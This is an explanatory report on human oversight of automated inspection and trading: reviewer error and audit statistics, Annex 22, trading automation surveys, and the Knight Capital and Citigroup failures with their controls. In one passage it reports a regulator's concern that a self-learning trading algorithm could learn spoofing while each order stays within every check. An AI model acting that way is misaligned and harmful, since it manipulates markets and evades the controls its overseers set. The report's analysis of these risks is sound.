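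Some factories use people's corrections to improve the system. *Automated Visual Inspection* (Klein, 2026) gives two examples, but Klein works for Zetamotion, an inspection company, and nobody has independently verified his figures. On a roofing line that runs at up to 850 feet (about 260 metres) a minute, workers kept correcting uncertain cases after the system started work. At Aviation Glass, which makes glass for aircraft interiors, inspecting a panel used to take more than 20 minutes and now takes seconds. Inspectors there gave a lot of feedback at first and less over time, which Klein attributes to the system's learning. But feedback would also decline if inspectors had become less inclined to disagree with the system, so a factory can't tell from the number of corrections alone whether the system has improved.

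### When a reviewer clears a real defect

Workers recheck rejected parts to save good ones. *Reducing False Rejects Without Adding Line Complexity* (Yadav, 2026) describes the usual routine, in which a worker pulls the part off the line, examines it, often clears it, and then returns it to production or scraps it if rework would cost too much. But the worker can also clear a defective part by mistake.

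In the earlier example of 100,000 parts, the system flagged 1,194, of which 196 were defective, and let four defective parts through. If reviewers wrongly clear 10 per cent of the 196, about 20 more defective parts go out, five times as many as the software missed, bringing the total to about 24.

At the earlier prices (2 dollars for a false reject, 200 dollars for an escape and 50 cents for a check), the review would cost more than it saves:

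| Treatment of the 1,194 flagged parts | Escapes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scrap them all | 4 | $2,796 |
| Review them without mistakes | 4 | $1,397 |
| Review them, wrongly clearing 10% of the defective ones | 24 | $5,397 |
| As above, with a second person checking every cleared part | 6 | $2,306 |

A perfect review saves 1,399 dollars, which is the cost of seven escapes. Review therefore saves money only if people wrongly clear fewer than seven of the 196 defective parts, or about 3.6 per cent. A second check makes review worthwhile again, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, and two people who look at the same poor image may well make the same mistake.

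The 10 per cent is an assumption, but experiments suggest which way reviewers might err. The students at the flight simulator trusted their aid too much, while the military cadets and members of the public more often overruled a machine that was right, as a reviewer does when clearing a real defect. Work at a reject bin may encourage this second mistake, because five out of six flagged parts are good and reviewers come to expect false alarms. The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that reviewers may also clear too many parts if they have to fill in a form to confirm a defect but can clear a part with one tap. None of these experiments used manufactured parts, so they can't supply the real error rate.

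Measuring that rate also requires agreement on what a defect is, because otherwise a manager can't tell a reviewer's mistake from a difference of opinion. Klein points out that inspectors, shifts and suppliers disagree about which flaws are acceptable, and that there are several defensible ways to trace even the outline of a bubble. He recommends agreed rules for severity and borderline cases, and sessions where inspectors compare their judgements.

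### Why escapes stay out of sight

A false reject stays in the factory, where people can examine it again, but an escape leaves with the parts that passed, and the factory learns of it only if a later test or a customer finds the defect.

A factory could count its false rejects any day by examining the bin, but its dashboard can show only the escapes that somebody has found. Even a factory that tracks every customer complaint may have no idea how many defective parts went out. Yadav, who works for the inspection company SwitchOn, seems to contradict this when he writes that false rejects rarely appear on factory dashboards the way escapes do, but he is describing what factories usually display.

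This difference can distort how a factory sets its threshold. With the higher threshold in the earlier example, the manager would see nearly 900 more good parts leave the line that day, but customers might take months to complain about the 16 extra escapes, if they report them at all.

Investigators do not appear to have traced any public recall to an AI inspection system passing a defective product. Xenoss reports that a contaminated chemical from a supplier forced TSMC to scrap more than 30,000 wafers, which analysts estimated cost 550 million dollars, but it blames limited inspection capacity rather than a wrong decision by software. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a company that recalls a product has little reason to publish how its inspection missed the defect.

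The closest documented failure involved reports of production problems rather than product images. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a medicines company whose AI tool read incident reports and proposed a risk level for each. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. A review of several months' results then showed that the tool had never rated an incident at one site as high-risk, although some should have been. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, while this site packaged them, and it gave low scores to reports that lacked words from that data such as "sterile". This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but it shows how people can check every decision and still miss an error that is visible only when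 the results are reviewed together.

### What an audit can prove

To find escapes directly, a factory can check a random sample of the parts that the system passed. Suppose a fraction *q* of all passed parts is defective. The chance that a sample of *n* parts contains no defects is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If this chance is below 5 per cent, a clean sample is good evidence that the true rate is lower than *q*. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for small *q* gives

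q ≈ 3 / n.

This is the 95 per cent upper limit on the escape rate after a clean audit:

| Passed parts checked, none defective | Upper limit on the escape rate | Escapes per 100,000 passed parts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 200 |
| 12,500 | 0.024% | 24 |
| 74,000 | 0.004% | 4 |

In the example, four of the 98,806 passed parts are defective, or about 0.004 per cent. To confirm a rate that low, people would have to check about 74,000 parts, three-quarters of everything the system passed, and find no defects. At one minute per part, this would take more than 1,200 hours, compared with 20 hours to recheck all the rejects. The system would probably fail the audit, because at that rate a sample of 74,000 parts contains three defective ones on average. To have a good chance of passing, a system would need a considerably lower defect rate.

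A clean audit of a few hundred parts can't show that the inspection system catches any defects. Only 0.2 per cent of the parts in the example are defective before inspection, so a sample of 300 would be clean about 55 per cent of the time even with the system switched off. The plant would need about 1,500 clean parts to rule out the possibility that the system does nothing, and about 12,500 to show that escapes had not reached the 24 that careless reviewers could cause.

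The same arithmetic applies to suppliers' claims. Klein reports a detection accuracy of 99.99 per cent at Aviation Glass. To confirm an error rate of at most one in 10,000, someone would have to check about 30,000 decisions and find no mistakes. The system saves just over 1,200 inspection hours a year, and each panel used to take at least 20 minutes, which suggests about 3,600 panels a year. If the claim is about whole panels, confirming it would take more than eight years.

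### When the production line changes

A plant could spread the work out by checking 300 parts on each of 250 working days, or 75,000 in a year. But the combined result is meaningful only if the system performs as well in December as in January. It often won't, because materials, suppliers, lighting, fixtures and customers' tolerances all change, as Klein notes. Engineers call these changes drift when they move production away from the conditions in the training data.

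Some drift is obvious. If a supplier delivers shinier steel, good parts may get higher defect scores, and the reject bin fills up within an hour. Other drift makes the line look better. If a lamp fades and scratches no longer stand out, defective parts get lower scores, so fewer are rejected and output rises. A worn tool may also start to leave a kind of crack that is new to the system.

Suppliers differ on how much of a problem this is. Yadav argues that a model which has learned the natural variation of good parts doesn't need retraining after every minor change, and that fewer than 200 images can be enough to train it. But the model can learn only the variation those images contain. A reader commenting on his article raises this objection with a hypothetical machine operator whose gold teeth reflect yellow light onto the product, which the training images don't show. The lighting tests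 described earlier are another reason for caution.

Retraining can correct drift, but it can make the system worse if engineers use only the parts that people checked. Suppose a worn punch leaves a hairline crack in 50 parts and the system passes them all. No reviewer sees the cracks, so no image labelled "cracked" enters the new training data. If the engineers also assume that every passed part is good, they add images of 50 cracked parts to the examples of good ones. A system such as PatchCore may then store the crack among its patches of good products and give later cracks lower anomaly scores than before.

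Reviewers' mistakes do similar damage, because each defective part they wrongly clear becomes a training image labeled "good". Testing the system on reviewed parts would not reveal any of this. In the example, the reviewed parts include the 196 defective parts the system flagged but not the four it missed, so it would appear to catch 196 out of 196.

Adding a random sample of passed parts to the training data removes this bias in principle. But sampling one passed part in a hundred would mean checking 988 parts, which would take more than 16 hours. With only four escapes in the whole batch, the sample would have about a 4 per cent chance of containing one. The cracks would be easier to find, but even if 50 passed parts were cracked, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that the sample contained none of them.

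### Cheaper ways to find escapes

Seeded defects are known defective parts that staff mix into normal production to see whether the system catches them. As in the pilot described earlier, catching all 150 of them would suggest that it misses no more than 2 per cent of such defects. When 0.2 per cent of production is defective, the escape rate is then at most about

0.02 × 0.002 = 0.00004, or 0.004 per cent.

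A clean audit of 74,000 parts gives the same limit. Seeding needs far fewer parts because every seeded part is defective, while nearly all the parts in a random audit are good. But seeding tests only the kinds of defect that staff thought to include, and the calculation fails if the true defect rate has risen. Staff also have to retrieve every seeded part, or the test itself will let a defective part through. Seeding the reject bin as well shows how often reviewers clear real defects.

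A second inspection method can find defects nobody thought of. For example, a bottle maker might follow the camera with a leak test. If the leak test finds 180 defective bottles, including four that the camera passed, the camera misses roughly 2 per cent of leaking bottles. This estimate is reliable only if the leak test doesn't tend to miss the same bottles as the camera. A second camera under the same lamp would be a poor choice, since glare could hide the same scratch from both.

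Alarms based on the system's scores need no extra inspection, but they can miss a serious loss of performance. On a line that makes 10,000 parts a day, the system in the example would flag about 119. On nearly every day, chance alone would cause the count to vary between about 87 and 152, so an engineer might set the alarm to sound only outside that range. If the system started missing half of all defects, the count would fall only to about 110 and the alarm would not sound. Tracking the scores of all parts, rather than just the number flagged, is better for spotting a faded lamp, because the change affects thousands of images. It still can't reveal a new kind of defect that the model scores as normal.

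So factories still need random audits to find types of defects that none of these checks cover, though a small audit will find only the common types.

### The strictest case: medicines

Medicine makers may soon have to follow detailed rules on AI in manufacturing. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) worked with PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates, to draft a new annex to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice. A public consultation ended in October 2025. EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments and expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026, but on 4 November Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft.

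PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* applies to AI uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It permits only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI, large language models and models that keep learning should not be used for these purposes. A camera system could therefore use a fixed neural network, but not one that updated itself after each reviewer's correction. Engineers may still retrain a model offline, provided they assess whether it needs new tests. Scilife, a software supplier, gives the example of a supplier's routine update that replaces the model behind a vial inspection system but leaves the screen looking the same.

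PIC/S also proposes that a new model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A manufacturer would therefore have to know how accurate its human inspectors are before replacing them. There must be enough test data for "adequate statistical confidence", including for each subgroup, such as a type of defect, but the draft doesn't say how much is enough. If a model's confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having it return "undecided", which works like the review band described earlier. The manufacturer must also monitor the system for drift, such as that caused by a deteriorating light.

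The draft does not require people to review every decision. A manufacturer may test a model less thoroughly if the model only advises a person who makes the final decision, but it then has to monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. Depending on the risk and the amount of testing, this may mean reviewing every output. Reviewing 100,000 parts at a minute each would take nearly 1,700 hours, so thorough testing will often be cheaper. Checking outputs one by one could also miss an error like the one in Bhandari's case, which showed up only when someone compared months of results.

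The exclusion of learning and generative models may not last. After industry objected (PharmTech, 2026), EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* announced a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 on how the annex could accommodate them. The questions for experts included how much human oversight such models would still need, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for them whatever the safeguards.

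The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seems to have taken a stricter position. In a warning letter in April 2026, it told a drug manufacturer that an authorised member of its quality staff must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The manufacturer had used AI to write product specifications and procedures, so it is unclear whether the FDA would require the same review for every vial that an inspection camera approves. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) warns that until the FDA clarifies how much review is enough, quality staff who could be held responsible for violations have little incentive to check less.

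## Which trading decisions do professional firms leave to machines?

Professional firms usually let machines decide the details of a trade, such as how to split a large order, what price to quote and which exchange to use. People set each program's objective, limits and operating hours, but they don't normally approve individual orders. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, reports that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. Much of this automation predates recent advances in AI.

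### The life of a trade

Suppose a pension fund decides to buy 10,000 shares in a company. Its broker's software splits the purchase into smaller orders and sends each to an exchange. The seller may be a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to both buy and sell. Afterwards, both sides check that their records agree and that the shares and money have changed hands.

| Step | What machines do | Usual methods | What people set or approve |
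|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to hold | Read data and forecast returns | Statistical and machine-learning models | The strategy, and often the purchase itself |
| Splitting a large order | Choose the size and time of each small order | Schedules and rules, often with learned forecasts | Total quantity, worst acceptable price, deadline |
| Quoting prices | Update the prices to buy and to sell | Pricing formulas with learned forecasts | Which securities to quote, maximum holdings |
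| Sending orders | Choose an exchange for each order | Rules and estimates of cost | Permitted exchanges, order limits |
| Checking afterwards | Match records and flag problems | Rules and anomaly detection | Corrections and reports |

Decisions about which investments to hold are often slow enough for a person to approve the result. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), an analysis by the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, describes models that combine prices with news, satellite images and transcripts of company earnings calls. It cites a 2024 Mercer survey in which 43 per cent of investment managers already used AI to bring in such data. For example, a model might rank 500 companies by expected return, and a manager would then choose from the top of the list. Some funds let a model calculate the holdings, so managers approve the strategy rather than each purchase.

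Choosing an exchange is a much smaller decision. Most shares trade in several places, and a program called a smart order router compares the prices and costs at each. FMSB notes that the choice may not be complex, but that a router can make it at great speed and scale.

After the trade, people deal with the exceptions. If the buyer's record shows 10,000 shares and the seller's shows 1,000, someone has to find out which is right. Such problems are expensive. According to AFM, penalties for failed settlements on the EU's main settlement platform averaged more than 52 million euros a month in 2024. Machine learning can predict which trades are likely to fail and sometimes correct them automatically. Language models can also draft firms' reports to regulators, but their drafts may contain plausible but made-up details when data is missing. AFM therefore advises against treating their output as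 evidence unless a person has reviewed it and the firm can trace it to the source data.

### How an execution algorithm splits an order

An execution algorithm breaks a large order into smaller ones because a large purchase pushes up the price. Suppose 2,000 of the shares the pension fund wants are for sale at 50.00 dollars, and another 2,000 at every two cents above that. To buy all 10,000 at once, the fund would have to pay five prices, from 50.00 to 50.08 dollars. Compared with paying 50.00 for every share, this costs an extra

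2,000 × (0 + 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.08) = 400 dollars.

That is 8 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) of the 500,000-dollar purchase.

If the algorithm instead buys 2,000 shares every ten minutes, new sellers have time to arrive. Suppose each purchase now leaves the price only one cent higher. The five orders cost 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 cents per share above $50.00, or $200 in total.

If news raises the price by a further cent between orders, the extra cost is back at 400 dollars and the fund has gained nothing by splitting the order. An execution algorithm therefore has to balance the effect of its own orders on the price against the chance that the price moves while it waits.

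A common approach is to trade more when the market is busy. The algorithm aims for the volume-weighted average price, which is the average price of all the day's trades with larger trades counting for more. It sets the size of each part of the order as follows:

shares to buy in a period = total order × expected market volume in the period ÷ expected market volume in the day

Machine learning can supply the volume forecast. Suppose a model forecasts that 100,000 shares will change hands during the day, 30,000 of them in the first hour. The algorithm buys 3,000 shares in that hour, or 10 per cent of the expected trading. If only 20,000 shares change hands in that hour, its orders make up 15 per cent of trading and probably push the price up more.

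This mistake costs money, but the trader's instructions limit the loss because the algorithm can't buy more than 10,000 shares or pay more than the trader's maximum price. FMSB's example of a limited role for AI is a similar design, in which learned models forecast prices and volumes while conventional code splits the order and sends the parts.

Other designs leave more decisions to the model. AFM describes self-learning algorithms, which improve by trial and error and adjust their trading pace to market conditions. It says they may achieve better average prices than a fixed schedule, but gives no measured saving. An irregular pace can also make an order harder to spot. If a fund buys 2,000 shares every ten minutes, another firm's algorithm may learn the pattern, buy first and sell to the fund at a higher price. AFM worries that self-learning algorithms will exploit such patterns more consistently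 than human traders could, and drive large investors to less transparent markets.

### How a market maker sets its prices

A market maker earns money by buying at a slightly lower price than it sells at. Suppose its software estimates that a share is worth $100.00, and it offers to buy at $99.95 and sell at $100.05. If the market maker buys and resells 1,000 shares at these prices, it earns $100.

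The danger is that it keeps buying and finds no buyers of its own. If it holds 3,000 shares when the price falls by 50 cents, it loses 1,500 dollars, as much as it earns from 15 such round trips. The software therefore moves both prices as the holdings grow. A simple rule is

centre of the two prices = estimated value − *k* × shares held,

where *k* determines how far the prices move. With *k* at one cent per 1,000 shares, the prices are:

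| Shares held | Offers to buy at | Offers to sell at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.95 | 100.05 |
| 3,000 | 99.92 | 100.02 |
| −3,000 (sold but not yet bought back) | 99.98 | 100.08 |

When the market maker holds 3,000 shares, it lowers both its buying and selling prices, so it is likely to buy fewer shares and sell more. Nobody approves these price changes, which may happen many times a second.

Machine learning mostly helps market makers estimate what a share is worth and how likely a customer is to trade at a given price. It can also help them avoid losses to better-informed traders. AFM explains that when these forecasts improve, market makers can offer better prices and keep trading when markets are volatile.

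A wrong forecast attracts the customers who profit from it. Suppose the model overestimates the share's value by 10 cents, so the market maker starts by offering 100.05 dollars for a share worth 100.00. Sellers accept, and for every 1,000 shares it buys, the rule lowers the offer by a cent. After 5,000 shares, it has overpaid by 150 dollars in total and its offer has fallen to the true value.

The rule alone can't keep losses small when the error is larger. If the estimate is a dollar too high, the market maker would buy 95,000 shares before the price it offers to pay fell to the true value, and would overpay by a total of $45,600. If people have capped its holdings at 10,000 shares, it stops buying after overpaying by $9,050.

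Firms usually keep such caps outside the model. FMSB lists limits on price, order size and holdings among the independent checks that apply before a model's output reaches the market. Warehouse operators similarly keep emergency braking separate from the software that chooses a robot's route.

However, trading can cause harm without breaking a numerical limit. AFM gives the example of spoofing, in which a trader places orders to create a false impression of demand. A self-learning algorithm tasked with selling might learn that placing buy orders first raises the price, even though nobody taught it to manipulate the market. Each of those orders could be small enough to pass every check.

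FMSB also recommends independent controls that detect prohibited patterns, but considers existing rules a sound basis for managing AI models. AFM is less confident that safeguards will last, because later training can weaken them. It wants firms to record when they retrained a model, how they changed its objective and when people intervened.

### Three cases from the FMSB review

FMSB's review sorts the uses of AI into three groups: tools that support staff, forecasts that feed into a trading system, and parts of the system that make choices, such as the router. It found that forecasts are the most commonly cited use in trading. It largely leaves out generative AI, which includes language models, because it is "not currently understood to be deployed in direct trading applications". The review is based on discussions with FMSB's members rather than a count of systems. Its three case studies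 are illustrative scenarios and don't describe named firms.

In the first scenario, a currency dealer uses language models to read news, central bank data and analysts' reports and turn them into a signal about market sentiment. Other models use the signal to predict prices, and a self-learning algorithm adjusts the prices offered to clients. The system then automatically checks each trade against limits. The language models are too slow to deal with clients or exchanges directly, so the dealer keeps them several steps away from both.

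In the second, two firms make markets in corporate bonds using self-learning agents that change their prices and order sizes with little human input. FMSB says the types of risk are the same as for other highly automated strategies, including the risk that both agents stop trading at the same moment. But it says this much autonomy would make it hard to test the system and to show that its controls are reasonably designed.

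In the third scenario, a language model has a much more direct influence on prices. When a client asks for a quote, the system searches emails, phone calls and past trades. It might find that the client has been trading less than agreed and recommend a worse price. Usually a salesperson sees the recommendation, but in some cases it goes straight to the pricing software. The firm may then struggle to explain why two similar clients received different prices. If firms operate systems like this, generative AI is closer to "direct" trading than the review's exclusion suggests.

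### What firms reported in 2026

The best recent figures are in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86 per cent used AI, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Only 105 firms answered the full survey, and 80 per cent of those had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

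Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that only 2 per cent of firms had agents with broad autonomy. If that is a share of the full responses, it represents about two firms. Even counting planned systems, fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to take actions such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

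These figures cover financial services in general, not trading firms specifically. They also count each firm equally, although the ten largest users accounted for 43 per cent of all reported AI systems. One large bank that let agents trade could therefore matter more than dozens of small firms that didn't. Conventional execution algorithms may not count as AI agents, so a firm could send thousands of orders a day that no person approved and still report no autonomous agents.

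The survey can't show reliably whether autonomy has increased, because its 2026 figure is a share of firms and the previous survey's figure was a share of AI uses. In that earlier survey, which covered 118 firms in 2024, 2 per cent of AI uses made fully autonomous decisions, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

### Embedded, but not autonomous?

*AI in Markets* (Lambert, 2026) summed up the FMSB review as "embedded, but not autonomous". FMSB's reasoning is that the systems aren't *fully* autonomous, because people supervise them and can intervene. By that standard, a market maker's software isn't autonomous even if it changes its prices a hundred times before anyone could react to the first change. Judged one decision at a time, the software is highly autonomous in setting prices but has no autonomy over which securities it trades or how many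 it may hold.

Professional firms seem to leave few trading decisions entirely to AI agents built on language models. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report from 13 November. This presumably refers to the decision to trade, since people could hardly approve every small order an algorithm sends. AFM likewise wrote in April that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread.

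Evidence that firms are handing over more of the decision is weaker. Gong writes that autonomous trading is moving from prototypes to early deployment, but he cites research systems and a benchmark, not accounts of what banks or funds do. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify market swings as its use expands in trading and elsewhere (reported in Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The warning shows that regulators expect more autonomy, but not how much firms already allow. Firms that trade with their own money also have little reason to publish methods that work, so public accounts may lag behind practice.

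The use of generative AI around trading decisions has clearly grown. It made up 56 per cent of the AI systems reported in the 2026 survey, according to Lewis Silkin, while the large general-purpose models behind most of it accounted for 17 per cent of AI uses in 2024. Most of these systems have nothing to do with trading, but a language model can influence trades even if it isn't allowed to make them. If its reading of the news raises a market maker's estimate of a share's value by three cents, the market maker's buying and selling prices both rise by three cents, and nobody approves the change. A firm could measure this influence by recalculating a day's prices without the language model's signal and counting the trades that would have changed.

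## How does an automated trading error become a large loss, and what stops it?

A trading error becomes a large loss when software repeats or enlarges it faster than people can respond. In 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million because its software kept trading on customer orders it had already filled. In 2022 a Citigroup trader in London mistyped an order, and the bank's software sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled it. Neither system was an AI agent. Knight's software followed fixed rules, and a person made the original mistake at Citigroup.

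### Knight Capital, August 2012

The fullest account of the Knight case is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

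The fault lay in Power Peg, a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter tracked how many shares Power Peg had traded for a customer and stopped it once the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg back on, it would keep trading after the order was complete.

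In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and activated it with the same flag, or setting, that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July technicians copied the new code to the eight SMARS servers in stages, but one technician missed the last server, where the flag still activated Power Peg.

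If a customer wanted 100 shares, the eighth server could keep buying 100 shares again and again without end. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customer's order was complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares, an average of nearly 19,000 trades per order.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. The trading also affected other investors, as Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in 37 stocks while their prices moved by over 10 per cent.

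Several checks could have caught the error:

| Check, in order | Why it did not stop the error |
|---|---|
| Staged release from 27 July | Nobody checked the technician's work, and no written procedure required it |
| 97 automatic emails before the market opened | They mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them |
| Checks on incoming orders | The error arose later, inside SMARS |
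| Price cap of 9.5 per cent | It did not cover these orders, which had arrived before the opening |
| $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected | No automatic block enforced it |
| PMON, a screen showing the firm's positions | It sent no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |
| Emergency response by technical staff | They had no procedure for disconnecting SMARS, and one attempted repair made things worse |

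During the attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then activated Power Peg too.

The emails were the best chance to prevent the loss. The first went out at about 8:01 and the market opened at 9:30, so staff had nearly an hour and a half to find the missing code. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up on PMON, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from because the account held trades from several sources.

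Knight also had a warning the year before, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. It had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, but nothing similar for SMARS.

### What a faster response would have saved

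Spread evenly over the 45 minutes, the loss was

$460 million ÷ 45 ≈ $10.2 million a minute.

At that constant rate, stopping the orders sooner would have limited the loss as follows:

| Orders stop after | Loss |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $0.9 million |
| 1 minute | $10.2 million |
| 10 minutes | $102 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million |

Knight probably did not lose money at a constant rate. Only one server was faulty at first, so the firm may have lost less per minute early on than the average. The loss also came from the positions Knight had built up, so it depended on later prices as well as on how long the orders continued.

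Even so, the calculation shows why an automatic limit is much better than a quick reaction. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, to a total of $6.65 billion. At that rate, they would have passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. If that limit had blocked further orders, and Knight had lost the same 6.9 per cent on the smaller position, the error would have cost about $140,000.

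A limit for the whole firm would have to be higher. A $100 million limit would have stopped the orders after about 41 seconds, and the loss would have been about $7 million, still less than if a person had stopped them after one minute.

### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader on Citigroup's Delta 1 desk in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *All fingers and thumbs*. The trader typed the value into the field for the number of units, which created a basket worth $444 billion, about 7,650 times the intended amount.

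Citigroup's system had two kinds of check. A trader could override a soft warning but not a hard block. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the two UK regulators that investigated, published notices from which the sequence is clear:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Warning window at 8:56 | It listed 711 messages, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling; the trader overrode all the soft warnings |
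| Two hard blocks in the order system | They stopped $248 billion of the basket |
| "Final Trade Confirmation" window | It gave a total value, but the trader went ahead |
| Other blocks | They brought the total stopped to $255 billion |
| Selling algorithm | It received the remaining $189 billion, to sell in portions over the rest of the day |
| Cancellation by the trader | It came after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion |

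The details of the warnings and the two hard blocks come from the FCA (2024), and the totals come from an FCA press release. The $1.4 billion is the value of the shares sold, not the loss on them.

The blocks stopped 57 per cent of the basket, but the rest was still more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended. No check rejected the whole basket, even though its size alone showed that something was wrong. The algorithm's slow pace limited the damage, because it had sold less than 1 per cent of its order when the trader cancelled. Firms use such algorithms mainly to get better prices, not to catch mistakes.

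According to The TRADE's *Trader's error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*, the control framework operated as expected, but the FCA found some of the primary controls absent or deficient. Citigroup's design was therefore inadequate, even though the software followed it. Better Regulation, a compliance information service, says the failings lasted from April 2018 to May 2022. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the PRA added £33.9 million in its *Final Notice* (2024).

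### Limits and kill switches

Pre-trade limits usually cover an order's size and price, how fast a program sends orders, and the firm's total exposure. Of these, only a limit on total exposure could have contained both errors.

A size limit on the whole basket would have been enough to stop the error at Citigroup, but it would have done little at Knight, where the average trade was only about 99 shares. A price limit would have caught some of Knight's later orders, once its own trading had moved prices, but it does not catch mistakes in quantity.

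A rate limit can reduce the loss when a program keeps repeating orders. Knight made about 1,480 trades a second on average. If a limit had held it to 100, and each trade had cost the same, Knight would have lost about $31 million in the 45 minutes. But a large broker may have good reason to send thousands of orders a second on a busy morning, so it cannot set the limit very low. The SEC described a more precise check, which compares the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. If a customer had ordered 100 shares, this check would have stopped the router from sending an order for another 100.

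Exposure limits have to include orders that have not yet traded:

exposure = value of positions + value of open orders + value of the new order

A position limit should count open orders as well as completed trades. If a firm with a $10 million limit holds $6 million of shares and has $3 million of open orders, a new $2 million order would bring its exposure to $11 million, so the system should block it. A system that ignored open orders would calculate $8 million and let the order through. Knight's position limits left out open orders in this way. At Citigroup, a limit based only on completed trades would have been useless when the algorithm had $189 billion to sell and had not yet sold anything. A limit that counted open orders could have blocked the whole sale.

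Staged release limits the harm from faulty software by trying it on a small part of the firm's trading first. Knight released its code in stages, but the new function was not due to run until 1 August, so the earlier stages could reveal little about how it would behave. Knight would have done better to check automatically that all eight servers held the same code, then send a few orders through one of them that morning. The SEC concluded that even a simple double-check by a second person could have prevented the incident.

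A kill switch cancels open orders and prevents new ones, but the firm keeps whatever it has already bought or sold. If someone had stopped SMARS after ten minutes, Knight would still have had about $1.5 billion of unwanted positions, assuming they built up at the average rate. To close such positions, a firm has to trade again, either by hand or with protective orders that take effect at a preset price.

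Stopping a program that is working correctly can also be expensive. If the program buys $10 million of shares and the switch stops it before it makes an offsetting sale, a 2 per cent fall in the price costs the firm $200,000. Staff may therefore hesitate to use the switch, especially if they aren't sure that anything is wrong. A firm can reduce this hesitation by deciding in advance when staff must disconnect a system, which Knight had not done.

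Monitoring should be separate from the trading program for similar reasons. A monitor that gets trade reports directly from the exchange can raise an alarm even if the program's own counter is broken. It also has to keep up when trading is heaviest, which is when PMON fell behind.

### What the US and EU rules require

The SEC adopted the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010, six months after the flash crash, in which US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. It applies to brokers with access to an exchange, whether they trade for themselves or let customers trade through them.

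Under the rule, a broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to block three kinds of order:

- orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, for each customer and for the firm as a whole
- orders whose price or size is out of bounds, singly or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The broker must also document its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The SEC postponed some of these duties from July to November 2011 but does not appear to have changed the core requirements since.

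Knight was subject to the rule when it lost the $460 million, and its compliance department had concluded that the firm complied with it. The department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, but not that its controls did comply. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

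EU rules specify the required controls in more detail. Since 2018, MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, has required firms that use trading algorithms to have resilient systems, suitable limits and safeguards against erroneous orders. A 2017 regulation adds limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires firms to test their algorithms before release, complete a yearly self-assessment, and have a kill function that can cancel all unexecuted orders at once.

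Two of the EU requirements address the kind of error Knight made. The system must disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff switches it back on. Firms must also monitor their trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event. If an alert had come after five seconds and staff had stopped the trading one minute later, Knight would have lost about $11 million at its average rate of loss.

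Later amendments have mostly added to these duties. Since January 2025 the resilience requirement has referred to the EU's rules on digital security in finance, and a 2024 directive strengthened exchanges' duty to halt trading in an emergency.

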